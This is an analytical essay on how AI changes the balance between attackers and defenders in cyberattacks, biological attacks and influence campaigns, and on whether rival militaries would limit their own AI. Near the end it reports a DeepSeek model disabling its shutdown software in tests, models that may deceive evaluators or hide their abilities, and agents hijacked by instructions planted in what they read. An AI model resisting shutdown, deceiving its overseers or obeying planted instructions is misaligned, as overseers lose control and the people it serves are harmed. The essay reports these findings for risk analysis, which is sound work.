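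Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate AI's combined effect for nine kinds of attack. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. If AI raised each factor by half, the expected damage would be about five times as large. They estimated that the AI of the time increased the damage in seven of the nine cases, and that it did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Human experts estimated AI's effects for only one case, and language models simulating experts estimated the rest. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

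Restrictions on defensive AI explain little of small companies' exposure to cyberattacks, since even a tightly limited agent could install approved updates and report suspicious logins. A small company still has to pay for the agent, connect it to old systems, and have someone respond to its alerts. Software suppliers may be able to do more than the company itself by installing updates automatically and making secure settings the default.

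### Which attackers can beat which targets

A small attacker using an open-weight model will probably fail in most attacks on a well-run organization, even if the organization's AI is restricted. Kimi K3 completed an attack on an undefended test network in only one of ten attempts, and a real target would also be patching its systems and watching for intruders. Open-weight models will improve, but so should the defender's tools. Restrictions would matter most after a fix is published but before the organization installs it, and during an investigation if the only available model refuses to help. The organization can prepare for a refusal by testing a model that runs on its own machines. It should also keep backups, since some attackers will get through if thousands try.

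The same attacker has a much better chance against a poorly run organization. Ransomware gangs caused severe damage before AI agents could carry out much of an attack. In 2022, one campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. A hospital with outdated systems would gain far more from updating them promptly than from using an AI with fewer restrictions.

The Hugging Face incident is the closest evidence of how a well-run organization would fare against a rival power. Hugging Face was already using AI to monitor its systems when it was attacked by agents running some of the strongest models in existence, with their refusals reduced. The agents got in, and the company stopped them within days. A rival's intelligence agency would add experienced people, patience and an effort to stay hidden, and it would not tell the victim afterwards what it had done. A restricted defender might prevent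 lasting damage from such an attack but should expect to lose some secrets first. Access to less restricted models and advance permission to disconnect machines would reduce those losses.

A rival power will usually be able to get into a poorly run organization, and lifting the restrictions on that organization's AI would do little to prevent this. A small water company is unlikely to find intruders like Volt Typhoon by itself. It needs government specialists to search its network and a way to run its pumps by hand if the computers fail. Without these, its safety depends mainly on the rival's fear of retaliation.

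## Biological attacks

In cyberattacks, states can usually do more harm than criminals because they have more people, money and computing power. Biological attacks may reverse that ranking, because a contagious disease needs no further resources once it is spreading. If each infected person passes it to two others, the twentieth round of infections adds more than a million cases, whether a government or a lone fanatic started the outbreak.

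The disease may also spread back to the people who released it. A rival power would risk its own population, army and economy, so Hendrycks expects superpowers to be less interested in biological weapons than rogue groups are. A group that wants mass death, or expects to die anyway, has no such reason to hold back.

This reversal depends on contagion. Anthrax almost never spreads from person to person, so an attacker has to expose every victim directly. A state can therefore use anthrax with less fear for its own people, and an attacker with more resources can again do more harm.

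### What states have done

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons program, and expanded it after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. The program, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) calls "shockingly large", employed tens of thousands of people and prepared smallpox and other contagious diseases as weapons, as well as anthrax. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's role only in 1992.

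Fear of infecting its own people did not stop the Soviet Union from making contagious biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program who moved to the United States, later said that planners meant the most contagious ones for total war. In such a war, the Soviet Union would have had little left to protect. Fear of infecting its own people might restrain a state during an ordinary crisis but not in a war for survival.

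States have used biological weapons far less often than they have made them. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, and in 1942 this reportedly made thousands of its own soldiers ill. An article in War on the Rocks credits a taboo with keeping states from using the biological weapons they possessed. CNAS says states held back because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It considered large attacks by states unlikely in the near term, although the US State Department had concerns about North Korea, Iran, Russia and China.

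A state could weaken this restraint by vaccinating its own people first. It would struggle to hide a mass vaccination, but it might vaccinate an army or a ruling elite with less risk of being noticed. AI that speeds up vaccine development could therefore make a biological attack slightly more attractive to a rival power, although it would also help the victims.

### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed at biology

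People who want to kill on a large scale rarely have the biological expertise and resources to try, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains. Aum Shinrikyo was an exception. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, a great deal of money and several trained scientists, including a chief biologist who had done graduate research in virology at Kyoto University.

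The sect tried several times to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, and neighbors complained about the smell. Later analysis showed that it had used a vaccine strain, which could not cause serious disease. The sect did more harm with a chemical weapon in 1995, when it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

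AI might have removed some of the obstacles. The sect's biologists seem to have lacked a critical colleague, and a capable model could have helped them notice when a result made no sense or a plan rested on a false assumption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI will give malicious people of average ability the skill they lack, so that more people will have both the skill and the motive for an attack.

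Aum also faced physical and social obstacles. An AI model could not have supplied a dangerous sample, done delicate bench work, kept a large conspiracy secret or made an impatient leader wait for tests. Lack of money probably did not stop Aum, since it could afford equipment and still failed. However, one sect's failure is weak evidence, and a group with better judgment might have succeeded without AI.

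### Trials with beginners

The largest laboratory trial of AI's uplift took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modeled the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory without technical guidance. The AI models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety filters switched off.

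Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it.

Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect or slightly reduced the chance of success. The interval also suggests that mid-2025 models were unlikely to triple a beginner's chances. The AI group did get further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

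The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues chose its size expecting 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. The actual rate was so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out several obstacles that a real attacker would face, because the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

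AI helped far more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the taxonomy of attackers.) Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times as accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and the share of correct answers rose somewhat less than fourfold.

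| | Laboratory trial | Computer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Models | Mid-2025 | Mostly from the first half of 2025 |
| Measure of success | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Accuracy on questions and programming tasks |
| Result without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Result with AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |

Both trials used models of roughly the same generation, so better AI does not explain the difference. A wrong answer on a written test affects only that question, whereas a wrong choice early in a laboratory project can ruin weeks of work. Beginners in the laboratory trial also had to carry out the advice by hand. Participants in both arms rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

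AI can therefore improve planning a great deal while improving success in the laboratory much less. Suppose a project needs both a correct plan, which a beginner produces 20% of the time, and skilled handwork, which succeeds 10% of the time, so the whole project succeeds 2% of the time. If AI raises the share of correct plans to 80%, overall success rises to 8%, and even perfect plans could not raise it above 10%.

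The handwork may be less of a barrier than it first appeared. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, reexamined the laboratory trial's records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting the handwork. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 finished the task. Notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable approach in their last attempt. The success rate for the handwork could therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

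Bad advice from the AI partly caused the wrong choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. The researchers did not run a new trial with people, and some participants who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical work anyway.

Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Bostock and Mak, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. Aum's record and the low completion rates in the trial are reasons not to rely too heavily on that argument, though neither involved today's models.

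As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to be conclusive. Newer evidence comes mainly from tests of models alone. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models scored 55% to 61% on a test of practical virology problems, on which leading experts had averaged 22% and beginners using AI 28%.

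The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that its forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift. The same kinds of forecasters had overestimated the success rates in the 2025 trial, predicting 27% with AI and 12% without.

### What developers say about their own models

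Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, and in September 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached only the threshold for known ones. The main concern with known weapons is that AI could help less qualified people repeat what experts have already done. A novel weapon might also defeat existing vaccines, drugs and tests, so it would endanger even a well-prepared country.

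Even if a model reaches a threshold, a user would still need materials and practical skill to carry out an attack. But Zhang notes in the taxonomy of attackers that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programs with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. In August, however, RAND's Steph Guerra said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

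The safeguards on hosted models are imperfect. In the computer trial, 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of trouble getting past them. The tests included legitimate scientific questions, so this does not show that the models would have helped with every step of making a weapon. Because attackers can turn to open-weight models, limits on hosted models mainly give defenders time to strengthen protections that work whichever AI an attacker uses.

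### Defenses that do not depend on outthinking the attacker

A company that makes DNA to order can check each customer and compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. If the dangerous material is on the list, a more capable attacker's AI doesn't change the check. The think tank CSIS warns in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that fixed lists would not be enough if new organisms became easy to design. CSIS considered such design well beyond the best AI at the time, but possibly closer than it seemed.

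Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced viruses that infect and kill bacteria. These viruses do not attack people, but a screening system that recognizes only known threats could miss a dangerous new design. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends checking the records behind an order before making the DNA, and enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment. These measures give a company grounds to stop an order even when it does not recognize the sequence as a threat.

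Surveillance can detect an outbreak even if no one knows who caused it. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater or patient samples and look for sequences that are unusual or quickly becoming more common. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found 30 days earlier will have one sixty-fourth as many current infections. As with cyberattacks, the warning helps only if someone acts on it quickly.

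Some stockpiles depend more than others on correctly guessing which disease an attacker will use. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but that vaccine would be of little use against most other diseases. Good masks protect against many airborne diseases, including new ones, if people receive and wear them in time.

Air filtration also works against many airborne pathogens, because it does not depend on identifying them. It can reduce ordinary illness too, which gives building owners a reason to install it before an attack. Filters do not protect people from contaminated food, and they are less effective at preventing transmission between people standing very close together.

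These measures can stop an outbreak without blocking every infection. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, defenders have to prevent more than

1 − 1/*R*

of those infections for the outbreak to shrink. The required share is half when *R* is 2, and 80% when *R* is 5. Filtration, masks and isolation can each contribute part of it. This is a real advantage for defenders, since their protection against a contagious disease can be incomplete and still succeed. But early victims may die before the outbreak ends, and the calculation offers no comfort against an agent like anthrax, which does not need to spread from person to person.

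### Vaccines and the cost of restrictions

Besides screening orders, restricted AI can do much of the surveillance, because it can search for unusual patterns without designing anything dangerous. Restrictions are a greater obstacle to developing vaccines and treatments, which requires detailed knowledge of the pathogen. If someone asks how a virus evades the immune system, a filter may be unable to distinguish an attempt to stop the virus from an attempt to make it more dangerous.

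Some scientists worry that tighter limits on AI would delay medical advances, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, which summarizes RAND's work on the subject, concludes that defenders' one advantage is better access to tools and knowledge. Limits that block their research would reduce that advantage, which could seriously weaken their defense.

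Vetting can restore some of the access that defenders lose when AI is restricted. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says that better biodefense requires secure access to state-of-the-art AI, curated data and people trained in both fields, and that these should be in place before a crisis. In November 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Google DeepMind also plans to provide trusted access to its frontier models. A large national laboratory can qualify for such access more easily than a small hospital abroad that sees the first patients.

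Even unrestricted AI would not remove the longest delays. In January 2020 scientists designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, so faster design work would have saved two days at most. AI can still help plan trials and run factories, and better designs may fail less often.

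Software companies can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, whereas health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time. Slow approval for an AI model is therefore likely to take up a smaller share of the total response time than it would in a cyberattack. A complete refusal could still delay the response by months if it stopped scientists from finding a treatment nobody had thought of. Governments can reduce that risk by approving researchers in advance and keeping suitable models on secure machines.

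### How the danger differs by attacker

An untrained lone attacker remains unlikely to succeed. The 2025 trial suggests that AI gave such people modest help at most, even when they were given a laboratory and materials. That may not hold for current models, which make fewer mistakes. But ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports an analysis that found cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker. Restrictions on the defender's own AI would make little difference at that stage.

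A trained scientist, or a small group that includes several, is more worrying than a beginner. Scientists already have some of the skill that beginners lack and may have legitimate access to a laboratory, so controls on outside buyers will stop fewer of them. Laboratories therefore also need to watch for misuse by their own staff. AI may also let scientists attempt more. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that expert users can have AI agents test and refine many more designs than before.

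The case that one small attacker can be enough is stronger for biology than for cybersecurity, because a single contagious release could be catastrophic and a defender cannot undo it by spending more. The record so far also shows that such attacks are hard to carry out successfully. The estimated risk from many small attackers would become much more alarming if a laboratory trial showed that current AI lets ordinary beginners complete the work reliably.

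A rival power can make known biological weapons without AI, as the Soviet Union did decades ago. According to the analysis that ScholarPeer describes, defenders mostly cannot block a state program and have to deter it. A rival also has reason to hold back because it could infect its own people, but that reason is weaker if the agent is not contagious or the rival expects to lose the war. Air filtration, surveillance and stockpiles would reduce the harm in either case. Restricted AI is probably enough to run these defenses, as long as vetted scientists can use less restricted models to develop treatments.

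## Influence campaigns

An influence campaign is an attempt to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Unlike a contagious disease or an attack on a power grid, it rarely does its worst damage all at once. Years of false stories may leave people a little less willing to trust an election result or a vaccine. So defenders usually have time to respond, and a single failure is seldom disastrous. But the harm sometimes comes quickly. After a teenager killed three girls in the English town of Southport in July 2024, people spread a false claim online that he was an asylum seeker, and riots followed in towns across the country.

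Defenders also struggle to tell whether a campaign has worked. A hospital notices when a cyberattack shuts down its computers, but a voter who has read a hundred fake posts may have held the same opinion before reading them. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election after the intelligence services reported a coordinated online campaign for the first-round winner. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed. The court may have protected voters from manipulation, but it threw out millions of ballots, so even the response can damage trust in elections.

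### Why a democracy cannot answer in kind

Christiano's argument that the larger side should win assumes that the larger side can copy whatever the smaller side does. A democratic government could run far more fake accounts than any gang, but deceiving its own citizens would do the damage it wanted to prevent. People who found out would have good reason to doubt official statements, including true ones. Unrestricted AI would not solve this problem, because the limit is on how a government may treat its citizens.

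Deceiving foreigners can backfire too. In 2020 and 2021 the US military used fake accounts to disparage China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines, according to a 2024 Reuters investigation. The campaign aimed to damage China's reputation, but it may have discouraged Filipinos from getting vaccinated during the pandemic.

### How persuasive AI can be

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI-generated content could be as effective as human-written content in experiments. Four later experiments compared AI with unusually persuasive people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analyzed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

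In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and then rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI persuader, without saying which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many more points each group of human persuaders moved people than the control chat did, and how many more points the AI moved them than the humans did.

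| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, and the best could win £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them, apparently because it could supply far more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters.

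Conversations containing more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which were which, so an attacker may lose little by lying.

In the fourth experiment, participants chatted with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with the control, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

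These experiments do not show that a hostile campaign would succeed. The researchers paid people to take part, and the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes with nobody arguing the other side. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the researchers could detect no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the AI might not do better than a friend or a family doctor.

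If a candidate leads an election by 10,000 votes, an attacker has to get 5,000 of the candidate's supporters to switch to the opponent to erase the lead. If 2% of those who talk to the attacker's AI switch, that takes 250,000 conversations. The AI could write its side of them cheaply, but getting 250,000 voters to chat for a quarter of an hour would be much harder. Repeated conversations might have a larger or longer-lasting effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

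### How far known campaigns have spread

AI companies often rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category 1 content stays within one community on one platform, while Category 4 content reaches mainstream media. The scale measures how far content spreads, so a high rating does not mean that a campaign changed anyone's mind.

The examples below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and three OpenAI publications: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

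| Campaign | What the operators had | Category | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | One operator making tweets in batches of 50 | 1 | Anthropic |
| Chinese posts about US data centers and tariffs | Likely fake accounts on X | 1 | OpenAI |
| Fake newsrooms run by a French advertising agency | About 70 websites, at least 8,913 articles and over 250 commenting accounts | 2 | Anthropic |
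| A Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and millions of voter records | 2 | Anthropic |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One operator making at least 300 false stories | 3 | Anthropic |
| A Russian-run "think tank", the International Burke Institute | A website and Telegram channels, most with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 | OpenAI |
| Rybar, a Russian network | A main Telegram channel with 1.4 million subscribers | High 3 | OpenAI |
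| Defense of an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Fake news pages, and articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 | OpenAI |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts on a local radio station | 4 | Anthropic |

Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, and the widest audiences came through state radio and television. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly reports that operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI for routine work such as research and translation, but had gained no breakthrough ability from it. Google's analysts did find a pro-Russian campaign that seemed to have cloned the voices of real journalists.

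These findings probably understate the danger. An AI company sees only the campaigns that use its own models, and it has some interest in making misuse look contained. The companies also stopped some campaigns before those campaigns could build an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, though that figure includes scams and hacking.

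The Breakout Scale is also little help in assessing campaigns aimed at a few important people, where influencing a few diplomats might matter more than getting a million views. Anthropic linked one operator to officials in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). UN experts had criticized the country's conduct in Sudan. The operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

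### What AI makes cheap, and what it does not

A campaign needs persuasive content, identities to post it under and a way to reach an audience. AI lets almost anyone produce the content at low cost. The operator in Bangladesh used a program that requested headlines and stories from Claude in fixed batches, and rotated through 29 accounts to avoid detection. The French agency published in about 20 languages. Small groups can now produce as much text as a state propaganda office once did, but much of it goes unread.

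How many people see a message depends heavily on who posts it. A Rybar operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The tweet from an account with 827 followers got 57 views, while the one from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000, more than 2,600 times as many. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues' AI was only about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters. A small attacker with no followers is therefore likely to lose to a state with a television channel, even if the attacker's arguments are much better.

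AI makes fake identities easier to create because it can invent a biography, generate a face and write plausible replies. But the operator still needs phone numbers, internet addresses and an account history that looks real, and platforms keep deleting accounts. In late 2025, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement described a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that October. The operator said platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

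The campaign belonged to a program with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so it could withstand the loss more easily than a small group. Even so, the most popular of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views. A state has the resources to keep trying after campaigns fail, and small attackers can now rent fake accounts from companies like the one behind the Malaysian platform.

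Impersonating a real person may suit a small attacker better than inventing a thousand people. Anthropic found that operators linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to hold live conversations with his contacts in his style. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, but an impostor can exploit trust that already exists. This group also had its own television and radio outlets, but the technique does not require them.

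States still have the biggest advantage in distribution. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for a radio station that the Wagner mercenary group had founded. Employees and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to write broadcast captions and articles for outlets that already had audiences.

Small attackers can sometimes reach a larger audience through news outlets. The campaign for the alleged cult leader got articles into regional Argentine news outlets, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. A Russian campaign placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who apparently does not exist. Editors can prevent this without AI by checking their contributors.

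### What restricted AI can do

Restricted AI is well suited to finding coordinated accounts, because the work is mostly reading and comparing. The French agency's websites were exposed partly because they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. AI can search millions of posts for shared wording, timing and account creation dates. It can also trace where material came from. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's site and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

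Waiting for human approval harms the defender less here than during a network intrusion, since most influence campaigns do their damage slowly. Approval also protects real people from wrongful removal. The Chinese campaign about data centers linked to real news stories on electricity prices, which many Americans worry about. Software can show that accounts act together, but an opinion should not count as evidence that an account is fake. Delay is more harmful when a false rumor spreads hours before a vote or a riot, so platforms need reviewers on call at those times.

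Refusals by hosted models are a weaker defense. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The wider Chinese program ran open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own machines. Hosted models do help investigators when operators use them. OpenAI uncovered the Burke Institute campaign because its operators had used ChatGPT to write promotional posts.

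Warnings have limits too. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Telling readers that a foreign government paid for an article would probably be more useful, but investigators first have to establish that it did. Publicizing an unnoticed campaign can also give it an audience.

A government can still use AI to persuade people openly. In other research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, though AI could also talk people into such beliefs. A health ministry could offer a chatbot under its own name, check its claims and let people decide whether to use it. Unlike an attacker, the ministry would not be free to lie, and many of the people it most wanted to reach might never open the chatbot.

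### How small attackers compare with rival powers

Restricted AI is probably enough to defend against small political campaigns most of the time. The attackers can write as well as a state can, but they usually lack an audience, and platforms can keep deleting their accounts.

Fraud is different because a criminal needs only a few victims. OpenAI described scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money people had lost to earlier scams. They used ChatGPT to translate messages, write replies in a lawyer's style and make a fake bar association card. The scammers' messages suggested that some victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify this. The donation experiment is more relevant to this kind of crime than to elections, because a scammer also needs to persuade only one person at a time. Banks can use restricted AI to flag unusual payments and delay them until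 the customer has spoken to someone.

A rival power can sustain a campaign for years, replace lost accounts and broadcast through its own media, with little fear of retaliation. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026) describes how Russia's wartime influence network has again become a global strategic asset. A defender's AI can expose the fake accounts in such a network, but even without restrictions it could not take a foreign radio station off the air. Reliable local journalism would do more for listeners who have few other sources of news.

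A rival could also gain influence by supplying the chatbots that people use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds and controls persuasive AI can decide which positions it argues for. A rival with a popular chatbot doesn't need fake accounts, because users start the conversations themselves and keep coming back. Few small attackers could build a popular chatbot, but a state might pressure a company that already has one. Defenders can use restricted AI to check for political bias by asking many models the same political questions in several languages and comparing the answers.

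## Whether a rival power's AI would run unrestricted

The comparison so far has been between a restricted defender and a rival power whose AI has no limits. A rival that limits its own AI is also handicapped, so the defender may need little or no resource lead to hold it off.

### Three meanings of "unrestricted"

An AI system can be unrestricted in three ways. It may never refuse a harmful task, it may act without waiting for a person's approval, or it may run without the safeguards that help its owner control it, such as isolated networks, monitoring and a reliable way to shut it down. An owner can remove one kind of limit and keep the others.

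| Missing limit | What the owner gains | What the owner risks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful tasks | Help with exploits, targeting and attack plans | Fairly little, if only trusted staff can use the system |
| Human approval before action | Speed, and weapons that work without a radio link | Attacks that nobody meant to order |
| Limits that keep the system under its owner's control | Very little that the owner could rely on | Losing the system, or damage to the owner's own side |

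A military has good reason to remove a model's refusals, because they could block exploits its officers ask for. It can do this and keep other limits. For example, a military cyber unit could retrain an open-weight model to write exploits, run it on a closed network, record everything it does and have an officer approve each target. OpenAI did something similar when it offered GPT-5.6-Cyber only to approved customers.

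A Chinese procurement notice from July 2026 is consistent with this. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the military wanted a DeepSeek model for a cyber range, where personnel practice on computer systems, and asked that it support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A model that refused to attack would be useless there. But mistakes on a training range do little harm, and the notice does not show how much freedom the military would give the same model in a real operation.

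### Why a rival might limit its own AI

Commanders want software to follow orders, just as they want soldiers to. In China this is also a political matter, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Communist Party. Mao Zedong set the rule in 1938 that the Party commands the gun, and the Party still places political officers beside commanders to keep the army loyal. Party leaders would have reason to distrust a weapon that might not do what they ordered.

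China's public statements support human control. In a position paper submitted to a United Nations conference in December 2021, China called on countries to keep weapons under human control and ensure people could suspend them at any time. In September 2026 a national standards committee published a framework for AI safety. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the framework warns that models may acquire permissions or resources without authorization, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. American developers restrict their models partly because of the same worries.

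These statements still leave a lot of room for autonomous weapons, however. In a 2022 working paper, China listed five basic features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, including a lack of human control throughout a task and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, one that chooses its own targets but can be stopped would be allowed, so China could drop human approval without contradicting itself.

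China's domestic AI rules are an even weaker guide to military practice. The 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", but they exempt organizations that use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Restricting a chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen Square killings would also hardly hinder its use in an attack on a power grid.

Chinese military researchers' writings are more useful than diplomatic papers because the researchers are advising their own side. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* summarizes several from 2025. One concern was that DeepSeek's V3 model, which suits small platforms better than the larger R1, sometimes gave unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators also found that its response times fluctuated and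 that its results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. Even institutions that favored DeepSeek wanted proof that it met military standards, as well as oversight that preserved human authority. Other analysts feared that commanders would be unable to follow the model's reasoning, making it hard to hold anyone accountable for a lethal mistake.

Newer models still raise these concerns. In October 2026, the Beijing group Fangcun AI found that a DeepSeek model often disabled software meant to shut it down, but rarely did so when told to allow the shutdown (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*).

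Unreliable weapons also kill people on their own side. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. An enemy may also be able to take over an AI agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports tests from September 2025 in which agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested. An army that relied on agents with this weakness would need to isolate them from anything its enemy could write to.

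### The Biden-Xi statement

China and the United States have jointly endorsed human control in one case, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over that decision when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reports that the Chinese government's summary echoed this. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

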